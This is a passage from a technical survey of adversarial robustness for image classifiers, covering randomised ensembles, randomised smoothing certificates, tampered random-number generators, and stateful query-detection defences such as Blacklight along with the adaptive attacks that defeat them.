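For standard DiffPure, with new noise during denoising and 100 denoising steps, the lowest of these figures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is MEFA's 41.76%. It comes from a sample of 510 images, which gives a 95% margin of about four points either way. Li and colleagues' 45.83%, for a larger classifier, is consistent with it. The two teams wrote separate attacks with exact gradients, and Li and colleagues found that further steps and samples no longer strengthened their attack, so a large further drop from the same kind of attack seems unlikely. A different kind of attack could still lower the figure. An undefended classifier scores 0% under these conditions, so DiffPure gives real protection against this attack, though less than adversarial training does.

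The 41.76% applies to a system that averages 50 purifications before it answers. For a system that purifies once, the figure is 43.53%, and it holds only if the attacker has one try. Du and colleagues found that the answer for a borderline image can change from one purification to the next, so an attacker who can resubmit images will succeed more often.

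## Whether randomness can add real robustness

Randomness can add real robustness, even though better attacks have removed much of the robustness that randomised defences seemed to have. A small example shows this for an attacker who knows everything except the next random draw.

Suppose an attacker can only brighten or darken the deer photograph, which classifiers A and B both label correctly. Any brightening makes A label it "truck" but leaves B right, and any darkening does the reverse. An operator who uses only one classifier always gets the attacked image wrong, because the attacker chooses the change that fools it. If the operator instead tosses a fair coin before each answer to choose between A and B, the answer is right half the time, because the change fools exactly one of them however the attacker brightens or darkens the photograph.

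The gain depends on the attacker having only one try. With two tries the defence survives 25% of the time, and with ten tries about 0.1%. Tossing the coin once and keeping the result is even worse, because the attacker can send a brightened image and then a darkened one, and one of them will work.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after the game in which one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ. They measure it with a gap, $\pi$. For a given image, $\pi$ is the probability of drawing a classifier that some allowed change would fool, minus the highest probability with which any single change fools the draw. In the example, $\pi = 1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Let $R$ be the error rate under the best attack, when the attacker has one try. They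 prove that

$$R(\text{mixture})=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[R(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big],$$

where $h$ is a classifier drawn from the mixture. A random mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members. To beat its best member, the average gap must be larger than the amount by which that member beats the average.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe an extreme case with infinitely many linear classifiers, whose boundaries lie exactly $\varepsilon$ from the image, one in each direction. The attacker can reach any one boundary only by using the whole allowance in that direction. Each classifier alone always fails, but a random choice among them fails with probability zero. The example is fragile, because in two dimensions an attacker with a 10% larger allowance could fool about 14% of the classifiers with a single change.

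### A game between attacker and defender

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives a general argument for mixtures. It treats the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier for two classes of image, and the attacker chooses how to move each image within the allowed distance. The attacker's score is the classifier's error rate minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, times either the share of images moved or the average distance moved.

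Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium if both sides use deterministic strategies, meaning one side can always do better by changing its choice. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only images near the classifier's boundary, where a move can change the label. The defender's best response is to reverse the labels in the strip along the boundary, since the images that used to be there have crossed it. A different attack then works better, so the attacker switches to it, and the defender must respond again.

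Their second theorem starts with any deterministic classifier $h_1$ and lets $h_2$ be the defender's best response to the best attack on $h_1$. A mixture then uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. If $\alpha$ is below 1 but above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the best attack on the mixture scores strictly less than the best attack on $h_1$ alone.

With a penalty on the share of images moved, $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, an attacker facing $h_1$ alone gains $1-0.3=0.7$ by moving an image across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move fools $h_1$ but not $h_2$, so the gain falls to $0.8-0.3=0.5$. The mixture also lets the attacker target images from farther away by pushing them into the strip, where $h_2$ gets them wrong. But this fools the defence only 20% of the time, for a net gain of $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, so the attacker leaves those images alone.

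The penalty is therefore essential to the proof. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the lower limit on $\alpha$ rises to 1, and at zero no value of $\alpha$ qualifies. The theorem does not cover ordinary robustness tests, because they do not penalise the attacker for altering an image. It also assumes that the attacker does not randomise. It guarantees that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier, but not that a single mixture beats them all, and the improvement may be tiny.

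Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of this kind for CIFAR-10. They trained the first network with adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples made against the first, then used the first for 80% of predictions. Under a PGD attack on the average loss, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Clean accuracy fell by two or three points.

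### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for any randomised classifier on a two-class problem, there is a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier may have to come from a richer family than the classifiers that the randomised one mixes.

In the example with A and B, suppose that half of the images are deer and half are trucks, and that the attacker can fool exactly one classifier at a time on either kind. The coin toss gets 50% right. A deterministic rule could label an image "deer" whenever at least one classifier does. It gets every attacked deer right, because one classifier still labels it "deer", but it gets every attacked truck wrong, because the fooled classifier also labels it "deer". The rule also scores 50%, and it keeps that score however many times the attacker tries.

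The general proof extends this idea. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier gives image $x$ the first of the two labels. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, a deterministic classifier $h_t$ gives the first label whenever $h(x)>t$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that

$$R(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt\;\ge\;\inf_t R(h_t).$$

The middle term is the average error rate over all thresholds. The randomised classifier is no better than this average, so at least one threshold must do about as well or better.

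A second example shows why the richer family matters. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe four data points for which every linear classifier has an error rate under attack of at least 1/3, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a rate of 1/4. Consider one rule that gives the first label if either classifier does, and another that gives it only if both do. By the theorem, their error rates under attack average exactly 1/4, so at least one of them matches or beats the mixture. That rule can beat every linear classifier because its boundary has a corner. However, the operator must run both classifiers for every answer, while the mixture runs only one.

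This result is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem because the attacker is penalised in Pinot and colleagues' game but not in Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' theorem. Earlier work cited by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues shows that, without the penalty, an optimal deterministic classifier exists for two classes, so no mixture can beat it.

With more than two classes, the theorem fails. Suppose the data consist of one picture each of a deer, a truck and a ship, all equally common. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared picture one label. The deer is safe only if both of its shared pictures are labelled "deer", but then the attacker can turn the truck and the ship into those pictures. The same applies to the truck and the ship, so at most one of the three original pictures is safe. A classifier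 that tosses a coin between the two possible labels on each shared picture has 50% robust accuracy, compared with at most 33% for a deterministic one.

This is a real advantage against one attempt, but a second attempt reduces the coin-tossing classifier to 25% and leaves the deterministic one at 33%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say their theory concerns average performance over the long run, not attackers who need only one success from many tries. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes, and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role there.

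### Attacks on random ensembles

In theory, mixtures can improve robustness, but those trained so far may lack the necessary gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) retested the training method of Pinot and colleagues in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* and found that its apparent advantage came from testing it with a weak attack.

The original attack had no sampling error, because with only two networks and known probabilities it could compute the average loss exactly. But the image with the highest average loss may not be the one that fools the defence most often. Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.9 from the image, and the attacker may move the image by 1 in $\ell_2$ distance. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the defence half the time. The gradient of the average loss points halfway between the two directions. A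 move of 1 that way goes only 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither, so the test measures 100% accuracy when the true figure is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, targets the member networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most. It treats each network as roughly linear near the current image, estimates where the nearest decision boundary is, and pushes the image across it. ARC keeps the new image only if the expected accuracy does not rise. For mixtures of binary linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every member labels the original image correctly and an adversarial example exists, ARC will find one. They also prove that PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

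The table gives robust accuracies under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

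On CIFAR-10, the random pair seemed 15 points better than the single network but turned out to be five points worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defence used each network and attacked it with ARC. The defence always did best when it used only the adversarially trained network. Giving the original attack more computation did not fix it. Ten random restarts raised the average loss, but they also raised the measured robust accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%.

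They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. An attack on one network left each of the others about 87% accurate, which resembles the example with A and B. If attackers could do no better, a random choice among the three would be right about 58% of the time. PGD on the average loss cut its accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC cut it to 14.88%, so some changes did fool several networks at once, although attacks on single networks had not found them.

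These results rule out only particular mixtures. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) later examined when such ensembles are useful and what their limits are. One limit follows from counting. If a defence chooses among $M$ equally likely networks and an attacker can fool at least one of them on an image, the defence fails on that image with probability at least $1/M$ on each try.

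### Randomness as a way of counting votes

Randomised smoothing uses random numbers for a different purpose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ would give most often across all possible noisy copies of the image. Like Hill and colleagues' averaged classifier, $g$ is deterministic, but the operator can only estimate its output from a sample of those copies.

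Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. Here $R$ is a distance, not an error rate. The result still holds with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$. Testers usually take $1-p_A$ as the upper bound on $p_B$, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

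With $\sigma=0.5$ and a lower bound of 0.99 on $p_A$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326$, or about 1.16, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee covers changing every colour value by up to five levels out of 255. It does not cover every attack at the usual limit of 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by eight levels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74.

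The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give the right label to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. For a given shift in the image, the worst classifier has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift. Moving the image by a distance $d$ lowers this classifier's share of correct noisy copies to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at a distance of 1 and to 50% at 1.16, where the vote is tied. The proof needs no other assumption about $f$, so it does not depend on how well anyone has attacked the network.

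An operator who uses a single noisy copy also gets some protection if $f$ is accurate on noisy images. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) bounds how far an attack can shift the probabilities of the labels. For $\sigma=0.5$ and an attack of size 0.5, no label's probability can change by more than 38 percentage points. A classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies is therefore right at least 61% of the time under attack, and Cohen and colleagues' calculation raises this bound to 91%. Noise can thus give provable robustness against one attempt, whereas $g$ is always right here and an attacker gains nothing by querying it again.

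Training $f$ on noisy images makes it less sensitive to noise. Gao and colleagues found that this lower sensitivity removes the apparent protection of random transformations, but smoothing depends on it, since a larger $p_A$ gives a larger radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier they used at a radius of 0.5 and 44% for the one at 3.

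### How sampling limits the certificate

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. They then draw 100,000 new copies, count how many get that label and compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, giving no label. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius. They set the error probability to 0.001, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ is not robust. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this allows up to ten false certificates on average.

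The bound is always lower than the observed share. To reach the lower bound of 0.99 used above, about 99,100 of 100,000 copies must get the same label. With only 1,000 copies, at least 999 must agree.

Even perfect agreement gives a limited radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound at error probability $a$ is $a^{1/n}$, so the largest radius anyone can certify is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(a^{1/n})$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $a=0.001$ this gives:

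| Noisy copies | Highest lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

The last tenfold increase in the number of copies adds only about 0.27 to the radius. These limits apply even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. A low certified radius may therefore mean only that the tester drew too few copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

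Everyday predictions need far fewer copies, because the operator only has to find the winning label. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains unless the top label's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant. If 100 copies split their votes between two labels and the error probability is set at 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with $\sigma=0.25$, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

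An attacker can exploit this rule without changing the label given by $g$. In the earlier example, an attack at a distance of 1 is inside the certified radius but may reduce the right label's share to 63%. With 100 copies, the right label then gets fewer than 67 votes about three times in four, and the system abstains. With 1,000 copies it would almost never abstain. The certificate guarantees only that $g$ keeps its label, so a tester still has to report how often the working system gives an answer under attack.

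### Known seeds and tampered generators

Both procedures have guarantees that hold over the random choice of noise, provided the image was chosen without knowing that noise. If the operator reuses the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knows them, the attacker can search for an image on which those patterns give the wrong result, even if almost any other set would give the right one.

In the earlier example, 63% of all noisy copies of an image get the right label. The chance that a wrong label gets the 67 votes it needs from 100 fresh noise patterns is about one in a billion. But an attacker who may change each of 3,072 colour values by up to eight levels can choose from as many as $17^{3072}$ images, so a tiny failure probability for each image is weak evidence that all of them are safe.

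A large enough set of fixed patterns can restore a guarantee. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over draws made in advance stays close to the original robustness with high probability, if the number of draws is on the order of the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on votes, gives a rough size. If the classifier is right on 90% of draws for every image the attacker could make, about 27,000 fixed patterns are enough to make it likely that the vote is right on all $17^{3072}$ of those images. The usual 100 are far too few for this argument. A defence may still resist attack without the proof, and Lucas and colleagues' fixed-seed version of smoothing held up as well as the original under PGD.

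Drawing fresh noise helps only if the attacker cannot predict or alter it. Computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic formula, so anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute all later numbers. A randomised defence would then be as predictable as its fixed-seed version.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who alters the noise. They modified the default random-number generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, and used it to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma=0.25$. One version of the attack made all the noise positive by changing the sign of negative numbers. The noisy copies then lay on only one side of the image, so the procedure could miss wrong labels on the other side. Among images that kept their label, 28% had a certified radius more than 1.5 times the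 original, and the largest increase was 81-fold.

The 81-fold figure overstates the typical damage. With 10,000 copies and this noise level, no radius can exceed 0.80, so that image's original radius must have been below 0.01. When Dahiya and colleagues used all-positive noise directly, the classifier also lost 87 of the 374 correct answers it had given with proper noise, a drop that an attentive operator might notice. A milder version that changed fewer signs inflated the radius by more than half on 9% of images.

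The attack needs access to the victim's software or hardware, but Dahiya and colleagues cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency put a backdoor into a random-number generator that a widely used cryptographic library adopted as its default. With default settings, the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the generator altered in the attack. Those tests check streams of bits for patterns, whereas smoothing needs noise with the right normal distribution. An operator should therefore also check the distribution of the final noise, and use a generator whose future output an attacker cannot compute.

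### Noise against attackers who can only send queries

The case for randomness is stronger when the attacker has no copy of the model. Lucas and colleagues, who argue against randomness in white-box defences, accept that it makes query-based black-box attacks harder. In 2021, Qin and colleagues studied defending against these attacks by adding a little random noise to each query.

A black-box attacker typically compares two candidate images and keeps the one with the lower score for the correct label. Suppose the true scores differ by 0.002 and the defence's noise gives each reported score a standard deviation of 0.02. With one query per image, the attacker picks the better candidate only 53% of the time. Averaging 200 queries per image raises this to 84%, but each comparison then takes 400 queries instead of two, so a budget of 100,000 queries allows 250 comparisons instead of 50,000.

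As with averaged gradients, the number of queries needed grows with the square of the noise. The defender cannot raise the noise indefinitely, because it also causes mistakes on harmless images. Instead of averaging, the attacker can use fewer queries by comparing images that differ more. If the scores differ by 0.02, a single pair of queries picks the better candidate 76% of the time. Larger steps make the search cruder, but they may be good enough. The attacker can also accept some wrong comparisons and take more steps, as an attacker using PGD can with noisy gradients.

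Attackers who see only labels face a similar problem. They often search for the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all ten halvings go the right way only 35% of the time. Asking five times at each stage and taking the majority answer raises this to 92% but takes 50 queries instead of ten.

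In both cases the noise slows the search but does not remove the adversarial examples. Noise small enough to leave ordinary predictions unchanged is usually too small to correct the prediction for an image that lies well across the decision boundary. An attacker who finds such an image by other means, for instance by attacking a similar model, avoids the slowdown. A tester should therefore report robust accuracy at several query budgets, include attacks that average the answers to repeated queries, and compare each figure with the result for the same classifier without noise. The need for extra queries protects a deployed system only if they take up the attacker's money or time, or if the operator limits how many one person can send.

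## Defences that remember past queries

A black-box search sends the classifier many near-copies of one image. A defence with a memory tries to detect the search while it is running by comparing each new query with earlier ones. The classifier itself stays fixed, unlike a model that updates itself on incoming data. Random noise only slows the search.

The label-only version of NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, sends many similar images. To get the deer photograph labelled "truck", it starts from a photograph of a truck and moves it towards the deer in small steps, as long as the classifier still labels the image "truck". It chooses each step by making four slightly altered copies of the current image and sending 50 variants of each, or 200 queries. With the default settings, a variant differs from its copy by at most 0.001 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about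 a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The next 200 queries start from an image only a small step away. The Boundary Attack doesn't estimate gradients, but it also moves in small steps, following the border between two labels, so each query closely resembles the one before.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector for this pattern. They believed it was the first defence to use past queries to catch someone making an adversarial example.

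### Distance to the nearest stored queries

The detector keeps a separate store of recent queries for each account. When an image $x$ arrives, a small neural network called the encoder, $E$, turns it into 256 numbers. The detector finds the 50 stored queries with the closest encodings, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(50)}$, and averages their distances:

$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big\lVert E(x)-E(x_{(i)})\big\rVert_2.$$

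If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack. The operator can then ban the account and empty its store.

Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but a slight rotation or shift changes the pixel distance a great deal. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images. One pair consists of a training image $x_i$ and an altered version of it, $x_p$, which might be shifted, rotated or brighter. The other pair consists of two different images, $x_j$ and $x_n$. The training loss is

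$$\big\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_p)\big\rVert_2^2+\max\Big(0,\;m^2-\big\lVert E(x_j)-E(x_n)\big\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

The first term pulls the encodings of two versions of the same picture together, and the second pushes the encodings of different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches $m$, which was $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. An encoding is also smaller than the image, at 256 numbers instead of 3,072.

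The threshold is set on harmless data, so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they all arrived in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries further apart, but the gain levels off at about 50 neighbours. With 50 neighbours, the detector cannot flag anything until an account has sent 51 queries.

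### How often attacks set off the detector

Chen and colleagues tested attacks that had to produce a specific wrong label while changing each colour value by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the number of detections is roughly the number of accounts needed for one adversarial example.

They also tested the detector against attackers who know about it. One attack, which they call query blinding, alters each query, for example by changing its brightness, so that the queries look less alike but the answers remain useful. In one version, a neural network learned to make the alterations. Another attack used widely spaced queries to train a local imitation of the classifier. The last column of the table compares the number of detections with the maximum possible, which is one for every 51 queries because the detector empties its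 store after each detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 100% |
| NES, large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 100% |
| NES, learned alterations | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack, learned alterations | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 36% |
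| Local imitation, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 51% |

The unmodified attacks and NES with brightness changes triggered the detector at almost every opportunity. Learned alterations avoided nearly two-thirds of the possible detections, but the attacker still needed 97 accounts to produce a single adversarial example. Much of the detector's success came from its encoder. A simpler detector that used pixel distance caught the attack with learned alterations only 12 times and the one with brightness changes 60 times instead of 481.

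### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Banning accounts doesn't stop attackers who can cheaply open new ones. Blacklight, a defence published in 2022, assumes they can, so it keeps one query store for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Blacklight works.

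Blacklight sorts the colour values of an image into bins 50 levels wide. It then slides a window of 20 values for CIFAR-10, or 50 for ImageNet, along the result and computes a hash of each window. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes. Blacklight keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects a query if about half the hashes in its fingerprint match a stored fingerprint.

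If an attacker raises every colour value by one level, about 2% of the values move to a different bin. Roughly two-thirds of the 20-value windows therefore keep their hash, and the two fingerprints still match. Blacklight needs only one similar stored query to reject a new one, compared with 50 for the earlier detector, so it can reject an attack's second query.

According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's developers reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. The developers planned to empty the store of past queries about once a day. They estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset before continuing would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

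A shared store also lets one customer's queries affect another's. If two people upload the same news photograph, the second upload matches the first, and Blacklight rejects it.

### What changes in a robustness test

As with other stateful defences, measuring clean accuracy before running an attack can distort the attack's results. Unless the tester empties Blacklight's store before the attack, the first queries match fingerprints stored during the accuracy test, and the attack looks weaker than it would be for an attacker starting from a photograph the system hasn't seen.

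The size of the store and the time between resets largely determine how long an undetected attack takes and how much it costs. Chen and colleagues calculated this for an attacker who uses a single account and spreads out the queries enough to avoid all 97 detections the attack would otherwise trigger. If the store keeps each query for 100 hours, one adversarial example takes more than a year. If the store holds the latest 10,000 queries, the attack needs about 970,000 queries, which cost about $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand, compared with about $20 without the defence. Storage is cheap for the operator. A customer who sends 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours fills 5.5 gigabytes, which cost at most $0.14 a month at the time.

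When many accounts share a store of fixed size, harmless traffic pushes out old queries. A test without such traffic can therefore overstate how far back the memory reaches. When each account has its own store, the number of accounts matters more, because the first 50 queries on each account carry no risk of detection.

When the defence rejects a query, the attacker also learns that two images were too similar. A ban reveals the same thing, but the attacker loses the account. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying bans so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused them. One such schedule would let the attacker send up to 10% more queries before each ban, so the strongest attack in their paper would need about 88 accounts instead of 97.

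### Attacks that need only one query

A white-box attacker searches for an adversarial image on a private copy of the model and sends only the finished image to the live system. The detector does not flag it because no stored query resembles it. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% white-box robust accuracy therefore still has 0% after a query monitor is added. The monitor can protect only against attackers who search by querying the live system.

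An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute on similar data and create adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the original. Chen and colleagues propose combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made for several other networks. This reduced the success rate of a one-step attack of this kind from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

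The detector does not stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified photograph. The classifier was right on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need to submit about 13 ordinary images on average to find a mistake.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

At a service that receives a million harmless queries a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms a day. If somebody also runs the Boundary Attack that day and sets off the detector 288 times, only 22% of the day's 1,288 alarms are genuine. If each harmless query has an independent 0.1% chance of an alarm and the operator bans accounts at the first alarm, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of being banned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical use may require a lower false-positive rate.

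Queries from real customers are often not independent, since someone may send successive frames of a video or photograph one product from several sides. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, sent every frame of 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces to three detectors as harmless queries, and repeated this ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames. PIHA, a similar defence that uses a different fingerprint, flagged 23.66%, and their own detector flagged 0.23%. Feng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million different small photographs. A rate measured on unrelated images is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a service whose customers send video.

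The reliability of an alarm also depends on how rare attacks are. When attack queries made up 1% of the traffic, Li and colleagues' detector caught 96% of them and flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. 98% of its alarms were correct. If only 100 queries in a million came from attackers, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 96 correct alarms and about 400 false ones.

### The re-evaluation of four defences

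Feng and colleagues tested four defences against attackers who adapt to them: the two already described, PIHA, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a classifier of malware on industrial devices.

| Defence | Store | What it compares | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One per account | Encodings, 50 nearest | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Shared | Hashes, nearest one | Rejects the query |
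| PIHA | Shared | Hashes of visual patterns, nearest one | Rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | One per account | Encodings, 11 nearest | Rejects the query |

Feng and colleagues' method exploits a weakness that all four defences share: their responses reveal how similar two queries can be before they count as too similar. The attacker uses these responses to adjust the search, keeping queries far enough apart while still making progress. Feng and colleagues applied the idea to six existing attacks, without assuming which defence was in place, and kept the defence on throughout. They ran each attack on 100 inputs per setting, with up to 100,000 queries per input.

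The table shows attack success rates against the three defences that reject queries. Each of the first three percentage columns gives the rate for the most successful of the six attacks, and the last gives the rate for the least successful after adaptation.

| Defence and data | Best, unadapted | Best, query blinding | Best, adapted | Worst, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 33% | 99% | 81% |
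| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 25% | 100% | 38% |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0% | 14% | 100% | 73% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 35% | 99% | 67% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 22% | 100% | 46% |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ (faces) | 39% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| IIoT-SDA, malicious software | 91% | 14% | 100% | 30% |

At least one adapted attack succeeded against each defence on nearly every input. In a larger test of Blacklight on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, success rates ranged from 83% to 99%, depending on the attack. The paper's abstract describes attack success rising from almost 0% to almost 100% with adaptation. This fits Blacklight but not IIoT-SDA, because SurFree, an attack that searches in random directions for the nearest boundary, succeeded against IIoT-SDA 91% of the time without adaptation.

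The 0% attack success rate against Blacklight depended partly on when the test stopped. The unadapted tests, like the earlier evaluation of Blacklight, counted an attack as a failure at its first rejected query, although a real attacker loses almost nothing by carrying on. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Blacklight caught only 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries and 5% of SurFree's. When Feng and colleagues let SurFree replace a rejected query and carry on, with no further adaptation, its success rate against Blacklight rose from 0% to 71% on ImageNet and to 79% on CIFAR-10.

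Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needed about 900 queries per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar per image. The largest reported extra cost was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet that used only the classifier's output labels and had to produce a specific wrong label.

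Feng and colleagues did not need to adapt their attacks to defeat the detector by Chen and colleagues. They ran the original attacks and switched to a new account after each ban. The attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images and needed from 2 accounts (Square Attack) to 21, with SurFree needing 3. The 2019 tests needed hundreds of accounts, mainly because their attacks used more queries. SurFree used 146 queries on average, compared with 14,720 for the Boundary Attack in 2019. The tasks also differed, since any wrong label counted as success for Square Attack and SurFree, and some of the attacks could see confidence scores. The number of accounts needed therefore depends on the attack as much as on the detector, and it falls whenever someone finds a more efficient attack.

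Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time when Blacklight required about 30% of the hashes to match instead of about half, and this change raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%. In a preliminary test on film reviews, Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%. An adapted version brought it back to 78%, though it changed a fifth of the words on average.

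### Detection against false positives

Raising a detector's threshold lets it catch queries that are further apart, but also makes it flag more pairs of harmless images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector of this type can do.

Their detector flags two images when their features $H(x)$ are at most $\tau$ apart. They assume that $H$ multiplies the distance between any two images by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. The attacker adds normally distributed noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\beta$ to each of an image's $d$ colour values, and the detector should recognise the noisy copy.

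Detection requires the features of $x$ and $x+\delta$ to be within $\tau$ of each other, which is possible only if the noise has length at most $\tau/K_L$. The threshold cannot be too high, however, because harmless images must usually stay more than $\tau$ apart. Let $M_{\mathcal D}$ be the average distance between two harmless images and $\alpha^{fp}$ the probability that the detector wrongly matches them. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives $\tau\le K_U M_{\mathcal D}/(1-\alpha^{fp})$. Combining the two conditions limits the detection rate $\alpha^{det}$:

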